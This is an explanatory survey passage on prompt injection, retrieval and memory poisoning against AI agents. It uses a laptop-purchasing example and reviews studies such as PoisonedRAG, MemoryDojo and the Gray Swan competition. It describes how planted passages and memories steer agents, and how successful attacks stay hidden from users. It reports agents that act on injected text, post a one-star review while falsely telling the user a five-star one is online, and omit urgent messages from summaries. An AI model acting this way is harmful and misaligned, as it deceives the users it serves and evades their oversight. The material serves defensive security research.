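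A model's hidden states can contain a strong sign of an injection even when the agent obeys it. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap. In one test, they used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly until the injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. Their hidden-state probes still detected the successful versions, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 respectively.

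They also examined the written reasoning at 634 turns where a probe had correctly detected an injection. In many of the cases where the attack succeeded, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In others, it mentioned the risk but the agent proceeded anyway. When the agent rejected the injected instruction in its reasoning, the attack failed in 92.9% of cases.

"Knowledge" may be too strong when the model's reasoning never mentioned a risk. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that best matched the probe was about a directive in a tool output, and a model can detect a directive without recognizing that it should be ignored. "Knowledge" fits better when the model wrote down the risk and then went ahead.

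Dong and colleagues used their probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passed 0.5, they added a short warning against injected instructions to the start of the model's reasoning, and kept doing so for the next three turns. They compared this with adding the warning at every turn, and with attaching a safety reminder to every tool result. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

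| Model | No defence | Reminder with each tool result | Added reasoning at every turn | Added reasoning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |

The added reasoning stopped about as many attacks without the probe as with it. The probe was still useful because it left most ordinary tasks undisturbed. On Qwen3.5-27B, though, a plain reminder did almost as well, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

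The defence probably works for the same reason as Ye and colleagues' attack with fake reasoning, since models tend to act on text they treat as their own thoughts. In the defence, the defender writes that text.

The results may also help explain why some models resist injections better. In Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the statements that best matched the probe were about injected instructions influencing the model's planned response. Attacks on these three succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that these models connect the signal more closely to planning. But the three are also the largest of the eight and may differ from the others in many ways that affect security.

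### Using these measurements on a real agent

A company that can't see its model's hidden states has to rely on the provider to monitor them, or monitor a small open model as a stand-in. According to Dong and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic already have classifiers that use activations to catch requests on harmful topics.

The probes that detect injections worked on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so there is now little reason to doubt that they can work on very large models. The other results may not hold at that size, because they come from smaller models. Ye and colleagues probed models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues patched and edited models with 9 billion or fewer. Nobody in these studies has shown that an edit that works on Qwen-2.5-7B has a counterpart in the largest current models.

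A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of clean tool results, and one result in 1,000 contains an injection. In 100,000 results, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real. That is acceptable if an alarm just adds a few lines of cautious reasoning, but impractical if every alarm stops the agent and calls the manager.

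Attackers can also adapt. Dong and colleagues used rewriting attacks to make the agent obey, but they didn't also try to avoid the probe. An attacker who knew which open model a company used as its detector could test injections against it in private. The edits by Yu and colleagues have already failed such a test. Against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed edit left the success rate essentially unchanged (26.3% before and 27.4% after). On Qwen-2.5-7B, an edit that reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 85.1% to 8.5% reduced that of attacks with a concealed meaning only from 74.2% to 62.1%.

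All four studies also concentrate on instructions. The forged records that Choi and colleagues planted contain none, so these results give little reason to expect a probe to catch them. The long passage on Birch's page may not contain any either. Ye and colleagues speculate that the tone of an enthusiastic product page could carry over into a model's attitude and make it more inclined to recommend the product. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, Birch could influence the purchasing agent without giving it any instructions.

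## How poisoned knowledge bases and memories steer an agent

The purchasing agent first looked up the company's policy, and the knowledge base returned a preference for a three-year warranty. Suppose the real figure is two years and someone planted the longer one in the knowledge base. Alder's cheaper laptops would have met the real policy, but the planted figure would have led the agent to order from Birch.

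### How retrieval picks a few passages

Retrieval compares the list of numbers for the query with the list for each passage. These lists are called embeddings, and a model called an encoder produces them. The program gives every passage a score:

S(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) · f_T(T)

Here Q is the query, T is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn queries and passages into vectors. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Some systems use cosine similarity instead, which also divides by the vectors' magnitudes. Only the k passages with the highest scores go into the context.

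The scores in this example are invented. The company's knowledge base holds 200,000 passages, k is 5, and the agent searches for the policy on buying laptops. Someone has added passages A, B and C, which give the false three-year figure.

| Passage | Score | Warranty it gives | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing policy, section on laptops | 0.86 | Two years | 1 | 1 |
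| Planted passage A | 0.84 | Three years | – | 2 |
| Planted passage B | 0.83 | Three years | – | 3 |
| Purchasing policy, spending limits | 0.81 | None | 2 | 4 |
| Planted passage C | 0.80 | Three years | – | 5 |
| Staff questions about ordering equipment | 0.78 | Two years | 3 | 6 |
| Minutes of a meeting on old laptops | 0.74 | Two years | 4 | 7 |
| Guide to setting up a laptop | 0.71 | None | 5 | 8 |

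Before the attack, three of the five retrieved passages gave a period of two years, and none gave three years. Afterwards, only one gave two years, and three gave three years. The planted passages added a false claim and pushed two documents that contradicted it out of the top five. The rest of the collection ranks below fifth place and isn't retrieved, so the company could add a million documents about parking and travel without making the attack harder.

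### The two conditions and PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, ran the founding experiment on this kind of attack. They identified two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage has to be among the top k for the target question. Under the generation condition, it has to lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. For a single passage, this gives:

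P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model adopts the claim, if retrieved)

Researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets, picked a wrong answer for each, and added five passages per question promoting that answer to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker could add text but couldn't read the collection or query the model. In the main version, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 answering from the top five passages, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. Without an attack, the system answered 70–83% of them correctly.

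An attack counted as a success if the response contained the wrong answer anywhere, which slightly overcounts successes. When people judged the responses for the first question set, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition. These are the results for the first question set, Natural Questions:

| Planted texts | Share of the five places they took | Attack success |
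|---|---|---|
| Built only to be retrieved | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised only to produce the wrong answer | 0% | 2% |
| Ordinary false text, not adapted for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

The third row is the most worrying for a company. On another question set, HotpotQA, ordinary false texts took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A well-written document with a wrong figure can therefore meet both conditions without special preparation, and a policy document with an honest mistake could too.

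### Larger collections, single passages and newer models

If only the top few passages matter, the attack should hardly weaken as the collection grows. Zou and colleagues tested this on 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times the size of their smallest collection, and success on the Natural Questions set fell only from 97% to 95%. But a later reproduction by Lin found that success declined as a collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. These results can both be true because new documents weaken the attack if they are relevant enough to compete for the top places, so the number of documents about the same question matters much more than the total.

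Five passages per question may be more than a real attacker could plant unnoticed. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its passages outnumber those with the correct answer. They checked 50 questions from the same set in a system that nobody had attacked, and for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Their own attack uses one passage per question. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks, partly by exploiting models' tendency to trust information that seems recent. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limit the attacker to one document per question.

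Giving the model more passages helps, though less than one might expect. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages per question, genuine passages entered the context and the attack succeeded less often. But in *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) retrieved 50 passages per question, at most five of them poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 64–87% of the time. The claim about outnumbering can still be true, because most of the other 45 passages may have been on the right subject without containing the answer, like the laptop setup guide that doesn't mention warranties.

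Many of these tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in the TRIS experiments. In a more recent master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a system that uses a DeepSeek V4 model to answer questions about UK building rules from a knowledge base much like the company's. The hypotheses and thresholds were registered before the first attack. Each of the 150 questions had a checkable answer, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the attack was meant to replace it with a false one.

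With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%, which is still high for questions about fire escape rules. The retriever returned the poison every time, even with only one planted passage, so the attack failed mostly at the generation condition. The newer model may not be the only reason for the lower rate, because the system could also put 20 passages in the context instead of five, and an answer that contained both the true and the false value didn't count as a success.

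The system in that thesis, LightRAG, also builds a knowledge graph, a network of entities and their relations that a language model extracts from the documents. A graph may offer some protection against poisoning because a false passage has to survive the extraction. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary poisoning lost up to 80% of its success against a system that answers from a graph, but they then built a successful attack designed for graphs. In He's experiment, an attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 questions, compared with 33 for ordinary poisoned passages. LightRAG puts original passages in the context alongside the graph's facts, so ordinary poison can bypass the graph.

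### When the passage leads to an action

Most of these experiments ended with an answer to a question. Someone who reads "the policy requires a three-year warranty" might remember that it used to be two years and check. But if an agent uses that false figure to draft an order for 40 laptops, the person who receives the draft sees a supplier and a price, and may never see the figure.

Like an injected line, the figure can affect steps before the order. If the agent decides to consider only suppliers with a three-year warranty, it might never open Alder's page or see its lower price. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the general path, in which someone gets a malicious document into the index, a later search retrieves it, and the model's output leads to an unsafe action. The survey characterises poisoned indexes by silent corruption and delayed effects, because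 weeks can pass between when the document is planted and when a search retrieves it.

Agents also make one part of the attack harder, because an agent usually writes its own search queries and an attacker has to guess those instead of the user's question. Zou and colleagues tested their attack on a ReAct agent that searched the collection step by step. The attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, compared with 91–99% for the basic system. The differently worded queries probably explain part of the drop, and repeated searches may also have brought in more genuine evidence. The agent only answered questions in these tests, so the results don't show how often poisoned text would change a purchase or a payment.

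A company's own agent may be more predictable. Anyone who works there can guess that an agent buying laptops will search for the purchasing policy, and its query will probably be much the same each time.

### How a false note becomes the agent's own past

A false claim can also reach the agent through its memory. At the end of an earlier session, the memory system may have saved Birch's praise of itself as a note that Birch was reliable on the last order. The retrieval step can't distinguish this note from a true record of a delivery.

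Attacks on an agent's memory differ widely in the access they require. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumes that the attacker can put records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA, short for memory injection attack, requires only the ability to send the agent queries, as an ordinary user would, but it can affect other people only if the agent's users share one memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups both with attacks that plant records to affect an agent's later retrieval, planning or actions.

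A stranger who controls only a web page has neither kind of access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points out that Zombie Agents, an early attack through web pages, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and that removing duplicates would stop it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a more practical attack, in which outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store an invented fact about the user. The assistant could retrieve and use that fact in a later conversation, after the original content was gone.

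*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent that had read such a text once did what the attacker wanted in later sessions. Yang and colleagues joined tasks from AgentDojo's four environments into long sequences and treated each task as a separate session. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, started every session with only the task and whatever its memory system retrieved in its context. The attacker's text appeared only once, in a tool result in the first session.

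The comparison covered five memory systems, each with a plain version of the attack and a version that another model had tuned against that system in trial runs. The table shows the sequences in which all tasks came from one environment.

| Memory system | Plain text stored | Plain text retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected, plain | Later tasks affected, tuned | Sequences affected at least once, tuned |
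|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The two conditions from PoisonedRAG also apply here. A-MEM retrieved the plain text in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.4% of those, which gives the 21.0% in the table. Graphiti's agent was almost exactly as likely to act on the text once retrieved, but Graphiti retrieved it much less often. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the attacker's text.

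With A-MEM, the tuned attack succeeded immediately in only 19.4% of sequences, but it affected the agent at least once later in 71.0% of them. Most of these attacks would have counted as failures in AgentDojo's original tests, which stop at the end of the session.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the text survives. In persistence, the memory system keeps retrieving the entry it stored in the first session. In propagation, later sessions create new entries that contain the poison, for example because the agent acted on it and the system recorded that action. All five systems showed both. If the purchasing agent orders from Birch because of the false note, its memory may contain a record of a real order, which looks like independent evidence. Deleting the original note would leave that record in place.

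Memory can also give text more authority than it had when it arrived. In MemoryDojo, the surrounding program puts retrieved memories immediately before the user's request. A line that first reached the model as a tool result, with no authority to give instructions, therefore reappears next to the user's own words. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned memories together can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

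The attack is weaker when the memory already holds many other entries, because the attacker's text has to compete with them. When the researchers first filled each system with about 48 harmless conversations and mixed together tasks from all four environments, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none with Letta. But the task sequences were long, so with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of them. An agent with a new memory is probably at most risk, but an attack that rarely works on a single task can still be likely to succeed eventually.

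### Filters and cross-checks

Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval and only four defences that act mainly on the knowledge base. Most defences act on the retrieved passages, to remove the bad ones or limit their effect.

Simple defenses worked poorly against PoisonedRAG. Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because the planted passages all had different wording. Flagging unnatural text, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, also caught many genuine passages, because a language model had written the planted ones fluently. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions.

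Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead measure how densely a passage is packed with words related to the question and its likely answer. Their filter discards passages above a threshold. They acknowledge that a high threshold lets poisoned passages through and a low one removes genuine text. For example, a good page of staff questions about the purchasing policy repeats each question and answers it directly, so it may look more suspicious than a rambling, less useful document.

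TRIS runs up to three checks on the retrieved passages. The first groups the passages with a second encoder and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages whose opening resembles the question too closely. In the third, a language model answers the question without any documents, and the system discards passages that clearly contradict this answer unless they contain evidence of a genuine update. By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree.

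| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Accuracy under attack with TRIS, compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 2 points lower |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 16 points lower |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 6 points lower |

The default adds about 12 milliseconds per question. However, an attacker who knew about the defence and reworded the planted text succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. Running the third check every time cut this to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question, so an agent that searches ten times in one task would spend about three minutes on checks.

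The third check would also do little to protect the purchasing agent. A language model may have learned in training who runs a well-known company, but not what warranty this company's policy requires. TRIS keeps a passage when the model's confidence is too low to judge it, so all three planted passages would pass this check. A model often can't use what it learned in training to check the documents a company most needs to look up.

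Another approach limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. RobustRAG, as Munir and colleagues describe it, produces an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a few poisoned passages can't control the result. In one of their tests, a simplified version at an aggressive setting cut attack success on HotpotQA to 1%, but only 5% of its answers were correct. Munir and colleagues say this result shouldn't count against the method as a whole. Still, HotpotQA's questions require facts from several passages, and a system that reads each passage alone will struggle to combine them.

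Voting also works only if most of the retrieved passages are genuine. In the invented example, one passage gives the figure as two years and the other three give it as three years, so a vote would choose the false figure. Zhang and colleagues' count suggests this problem is common, since most questions had fewer than three relevant passages to begin with. If the same person had added passages A, B and C, the company could count them as one vote, which would at least produce a tie, but it would need a reliable record of who added each passage.

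### Trusting documents by where they came from

Defences based on a document's origin don't need to judge whether its claims are plausible. In one study that He cites, labelling each document's credibility reduced a graph attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. The poisoned documents were labelled but not removed, so they still reached the model, which often relied on them.

The thesis tested three defences in every combination. The first, a stricter rule, dropped every retrieved passage whose document wasn't on an approved list. The second checked the graph against a table of official values, and the third withheld any answer it couldn't confirm from the cited evidence. Six of the seven combinations met the registered target for attack success.

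But every combination that included the third layer met the target by refusing to answer 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on a clean knowledge base fell by up to 74 percentage points. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system that answered nothing would score perfectly. The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main set-up, but a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

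The list also blocked less than it appeared to. In a second set of tests, the thesis left a genuine amendment off the list to see how much accuracy would fall, and found no measurable loss. The filter had removed the amendment's passages, but for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions. Those descriptions don't record which document they came from, and poisoned text also reached the model through them.

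Limiting an agent to a list of approved documents doesn't ensure that their contents are accurate either. If an employee with permission to edit the purchasing policy changes "two years" to "three", the false figure comes from an approved document.

Memory is harder to protect in this way because the agent writes its notes itself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. It also finds that storing and retrieving more memories, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more opportunities. Storing less is only a partial answer. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract selected facts from each session, stored the plain attack in 60.8% of sequences and the tuned one in 77.4%. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive this kind of selection. Warnings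 in the prompt aren't dependable either, since *Hidden in Memory* found that their effect varied between models and attacks.

### Accurate citations to false passages

Suppose the agent's closing message cites planted passage B for the three-year preference. The citation is correct in that the agent retrieved the passage and the passage gives three years. The model may well have relied on it, too. If it did, the citation would satisfy both of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' kinds of attribution, because the passage led the model to the statement and supports it, but neither kind tests whether the passage is true.

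A citation can therefore make a poisoned answer more convincing. The manager opens a link to a document in the company's own knowledge base and finds what the agent reported. In the building rules experiment, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers with a strongly assertive tone fell by only 4.3 points. Wrong answers came with citations just as right ones did, and readers couldn't have identified them by their tone.

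A more useful citation would identify the exact document, its edition and the date it took effect, as He recommends for building rules. The manager could then compare passage B with the policy the company approved and see that the figures differ. A note in memory, such as the one about Birch, often gives the manager nothing to compare it with.

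## How manipulation skews answers and hides itself from the user

If someone plants a false warranty figure in the knowledge base, the manager can find the error by looking up the approved policy. But an answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In its closing message, the purchasing agent could put Birch ahead of Alder because of a line on Birch's page, or leave out Alder's faster delivery.

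### What the user could notice

Outside text can skew the agent's message in at least five ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Kind of skew | What the agent might tell the manager | What the manager could notice |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The policy prefers a three-year warranty, when it really prefers two | The wrong figure, after looking up the approved policy |
| Changed ranking | Birch first and Alder second, with true facts about both | Nothing in a single answer, because Birch is a reasonable choice |
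| Slanted summary | Birch has "full business support", while Alder has "only a two-year warranty" | The tone, or the missing delivery times, after reading both pages |
| Omitted item | Nothing about a third supplier whose page the agent also read | Nothing, unless the manager already knows of that supplier |
| False report | The order is saved as a draft, when the agent has submitted it | The real status, after opening the order system |

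A false fact is in principle the easiest manipulation to check, because the correct value exists somewhere. But people often check a fact by looking for a second source, and an attacker can plant several documents that agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this kind of agreement, which raises an alarm when the same words strongly influence the model in several retrieved documents. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. On 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. The sample and the models were small, but the result makes sense, because both this detector and a user can struggle to tell honest documents that agree from planted ones.

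A changed ranking is harder to detect because it only shows up over many runs, and the manager sees just one. Suppose the agent chooses Birch in 50% of runs without the long passage on Birch's page and in 60% of runs with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test would require about 390 runs with the passage and 390 without. If the passage raised the rate to 90%, about 20 of each would be enough.

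When an agent leaves information out, the user has nothing in the answer to check. Infosecurity Magazine describes an injection, one of several Forcepoint found on live websites, that falsely told AI systems the copyright owner had forbidden them to answer questions about the page. If an agent obeyed without mentioning this, the user might never learn that the page existed.

### Opinions and recommendations

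On a controversial question, the user has no correct answer to compare with. *FlippedRAG* (2025) tested whether an attacker could change the stance of a retrieval system's answers to such questions by altering a few documents. The attacker couldn't see inside the system, so the researchers used a substitute retriever to work out which changes would get the documents retrieved. Across four subject areas, the opinion polarity of the answers shifted by an average of 50% in the intended direction. Polarity describes how far an answer leans for or against something, so this doesn't necessarily mean that half the answers changed sides. The researchers tried several defences and found them insufficient.

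Companies are already trying to influence AI assistants' recommendations. In a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary websites that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts in links sent by e-mail. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

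Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how often assistants stored these instructions or how much their later recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its figures therefore show that real businesses want to do this, but not how well it works. MemoryDojo's results make some effect plausible, since text that an agent stored once could change the agent's behavior in later sessions.

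Ranking instructions by role offers little protection against these buttons, because the text in the link arrives as the user's own message. The user can hover over the link to see the full prompt, or look through the assistant's saved memories afterwards. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This check is weaker because the models that Hao and colleagues questioned about a planted influence mostly made up another reason.

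A similar problem could arise in peer review if a reviewer uses an AI assistant. A submitted paper could contain a request for a favourable assessment, hidden in white text. The assistant might then describe the paper's real strengths at length and treat a serious flaw as minor. An editor would see an ordinary positive review, and the reviewer could find the cause only by extracting the paper's text or reading the paper closely enough to disagree with the assistant.

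Even researchers with a full record of the run find partial influence hard to measure. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two methods to judge 14,560 runs of an agent system under attack. The methods gave similar counts of fully successful attacks, 819 and 772, but one classed 298 runs as partial compliance and the other 1,060. By the stricter method, in another 21.6% of runs the attacker's text reached the model but the record showed neither full nor partial success. A slightly slanted answer could easily fall into that group.

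### The Gray Swan competition

Most tests of prompt injection count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the three-week competition, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta.

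The agent used tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an e-mail or a comment in a file. The agent read this text near the end of a prepared conversation and then had one turn to respond, with as many tool calls as it needed.

In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Fixed code tested whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible response on up to three criteria. Another seven scenarios used only the code, and two used only the language model. One of the language model's criteria was always concealment, which could mean disguising the action's purpose rather than hiding the action. In one coding scenario, the agent had to run a destructive command and present it as routine maintenance, so the user would read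 about the command but get a false reason for it.

In the competition's e-mail scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a message about an important contract deadline and a fake marketing e-mail with the attacker's text. In a successful attack, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and everything in it can be true. Because the message no longer appears as unread in the inbox either, the user loses both of the usual ways to find out about the deadline.

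In another scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, one of which contains text that poses as a change in the site's policy. The assistant then posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star review is online. This false report is easier to discover, because the user only has to open the product page.

Participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported results cover 37 scenarios, excluding the four from a pilot round. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

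These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its response didn't reveal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues also report how often attacks that passed the first check passed the second. Dividing the overall rate by that share gives an estimate of how often each Claude model took the harmful action. The estimate is rough because nine scenarios used only one check.

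| Model | Took the harmful action | Of those, also passed the check on the response | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.5 therefore took the harmful action at about four times the 0.5% rate, but it usually said something that could have alerted the user. That helps a lot if the agent marked an e-mail as read, which the user can undo, but much less if it sent a confidential file to a stranger.

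The scoring also counts unsubmitted attempts as failures, even if a few of them would have passed. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts.

Other features of the competition made attacks easier than usual. Attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any filters outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right for hidden attacks under these conditions, but the rates aren't an upper bound on all harmful actions, since they leave out most of those the agent revealed.

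All but three models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three that did reason, so a lack of reasoning can't explain why it did worst. The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks. They tested Kimi K2, which can't process images, on 2,449 of them. Of these, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it, which suggests that reasoning helped that model modestly.

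Effort was uneven too. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, though most models still faced between 130 and 160 people. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw only randomised names for the models, so they couldn't deliberately go easier on one company.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the competition. On the rerun attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But several models share the underlying weakness. The 44 rerun attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, and one template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

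### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios include destroying data and making unintended payments. Beam is also part of a newer contest in which people attack agent products as companies release them. That should give a better idea of the risk to ordinary users than tests with the filters turned off.

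For Beam, Gray Swan also used Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from the competition. Shade's injections started from 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, and it made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but according to Reflection AI, a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The injections only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so this result doesn't show how many would have stayed hidden.

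Reflection AI's own tests suggest how normal a successful attack can look. The company planted a fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in tool results and graded the user's task and the attacker's task separately. In one set of 560 attacked runs, the attack succeeded against the model Inkling 1T 45.4% of the time. The model still completed 75.0% of user tasks, compared with 76.7% without attacks. Since the two rates under attack add up to 120.4%, the model must have completed both tasks in at least 20.4% of the attacked runs. A user who checked only whether their task was done would have seen nothing wrong in those runs.

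A short instruction to treat tool results as data lowered that attack's success rate against Inkling 1T to 4.6%. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 in the same test, even without the instruction. But the test used a fixed message, which developers can prepare for much more easily than the attacks devised by 464 people competing for money.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports less reassuring results. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded when scored by a language-model judge and 15.4% when scored by a fixed-rule check. More capable models didn't always do better. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

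### Why the final answer leaves the attack out

An agent can hide an attack without anything like an intention to deceive. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divided successful attacks on AgentDojo into overt ones, which the final response revealed, and covert ones, which it didn't:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

GPT-4o classified the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers. These are the results for a standard AgentDojo attack that poses as an urgent note from the user:

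| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden | Hidden share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |

All four models are old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The explanation for why some attacks stay hidden is more likely to still apply. Lee and colleagues examined what the agent did after completing the attacker's task in 2,087 successful attacks. It went back to the user's task before answering in 68% of the attacks that its response didn't reveal, and stopped after the attacker's task in 71% of those that its response did reveal.

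The final response tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the purchasing agent e-mails the company's contracts to a stranger and then finishes the laptop order, its final response will probably describe the order and leave out the e-mail.

Lee and colleagues tested this by changing existing attacks so that the agent was more likely to return to the user's task. For one attack on LLaMA-3.3-70B, the share of successful attacks that were hidden rose from 8% to 70%. This is good evidence that the order of events matters, but the order can't be the whole explanation, since roughly three in ten cases in each group didn't follow the pattern. The result also means that an agent's ability to finish a job after an interruption, though useful, can make an attack harder to notice.

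A defence can stop most attacks but leave the user little chance of noticing the rest. Task Shield checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's request. With Qwen3-235B, it cut the success rate of the attack in the table from 37.6% to 11.1%, but 92% of the attacks that still succeeded were hidden from the user, up from 79% without the defence.

### A complete log and a user who reads only the answer

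The log of the e-mail scenario contains everything the user needs to discover the attack, including the marketing e-mail, the deadline message, and the tool call that marked that message as read. But the summary looks fine, so the user has little reason to open the log. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agent products show a history of tool calls, but that these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

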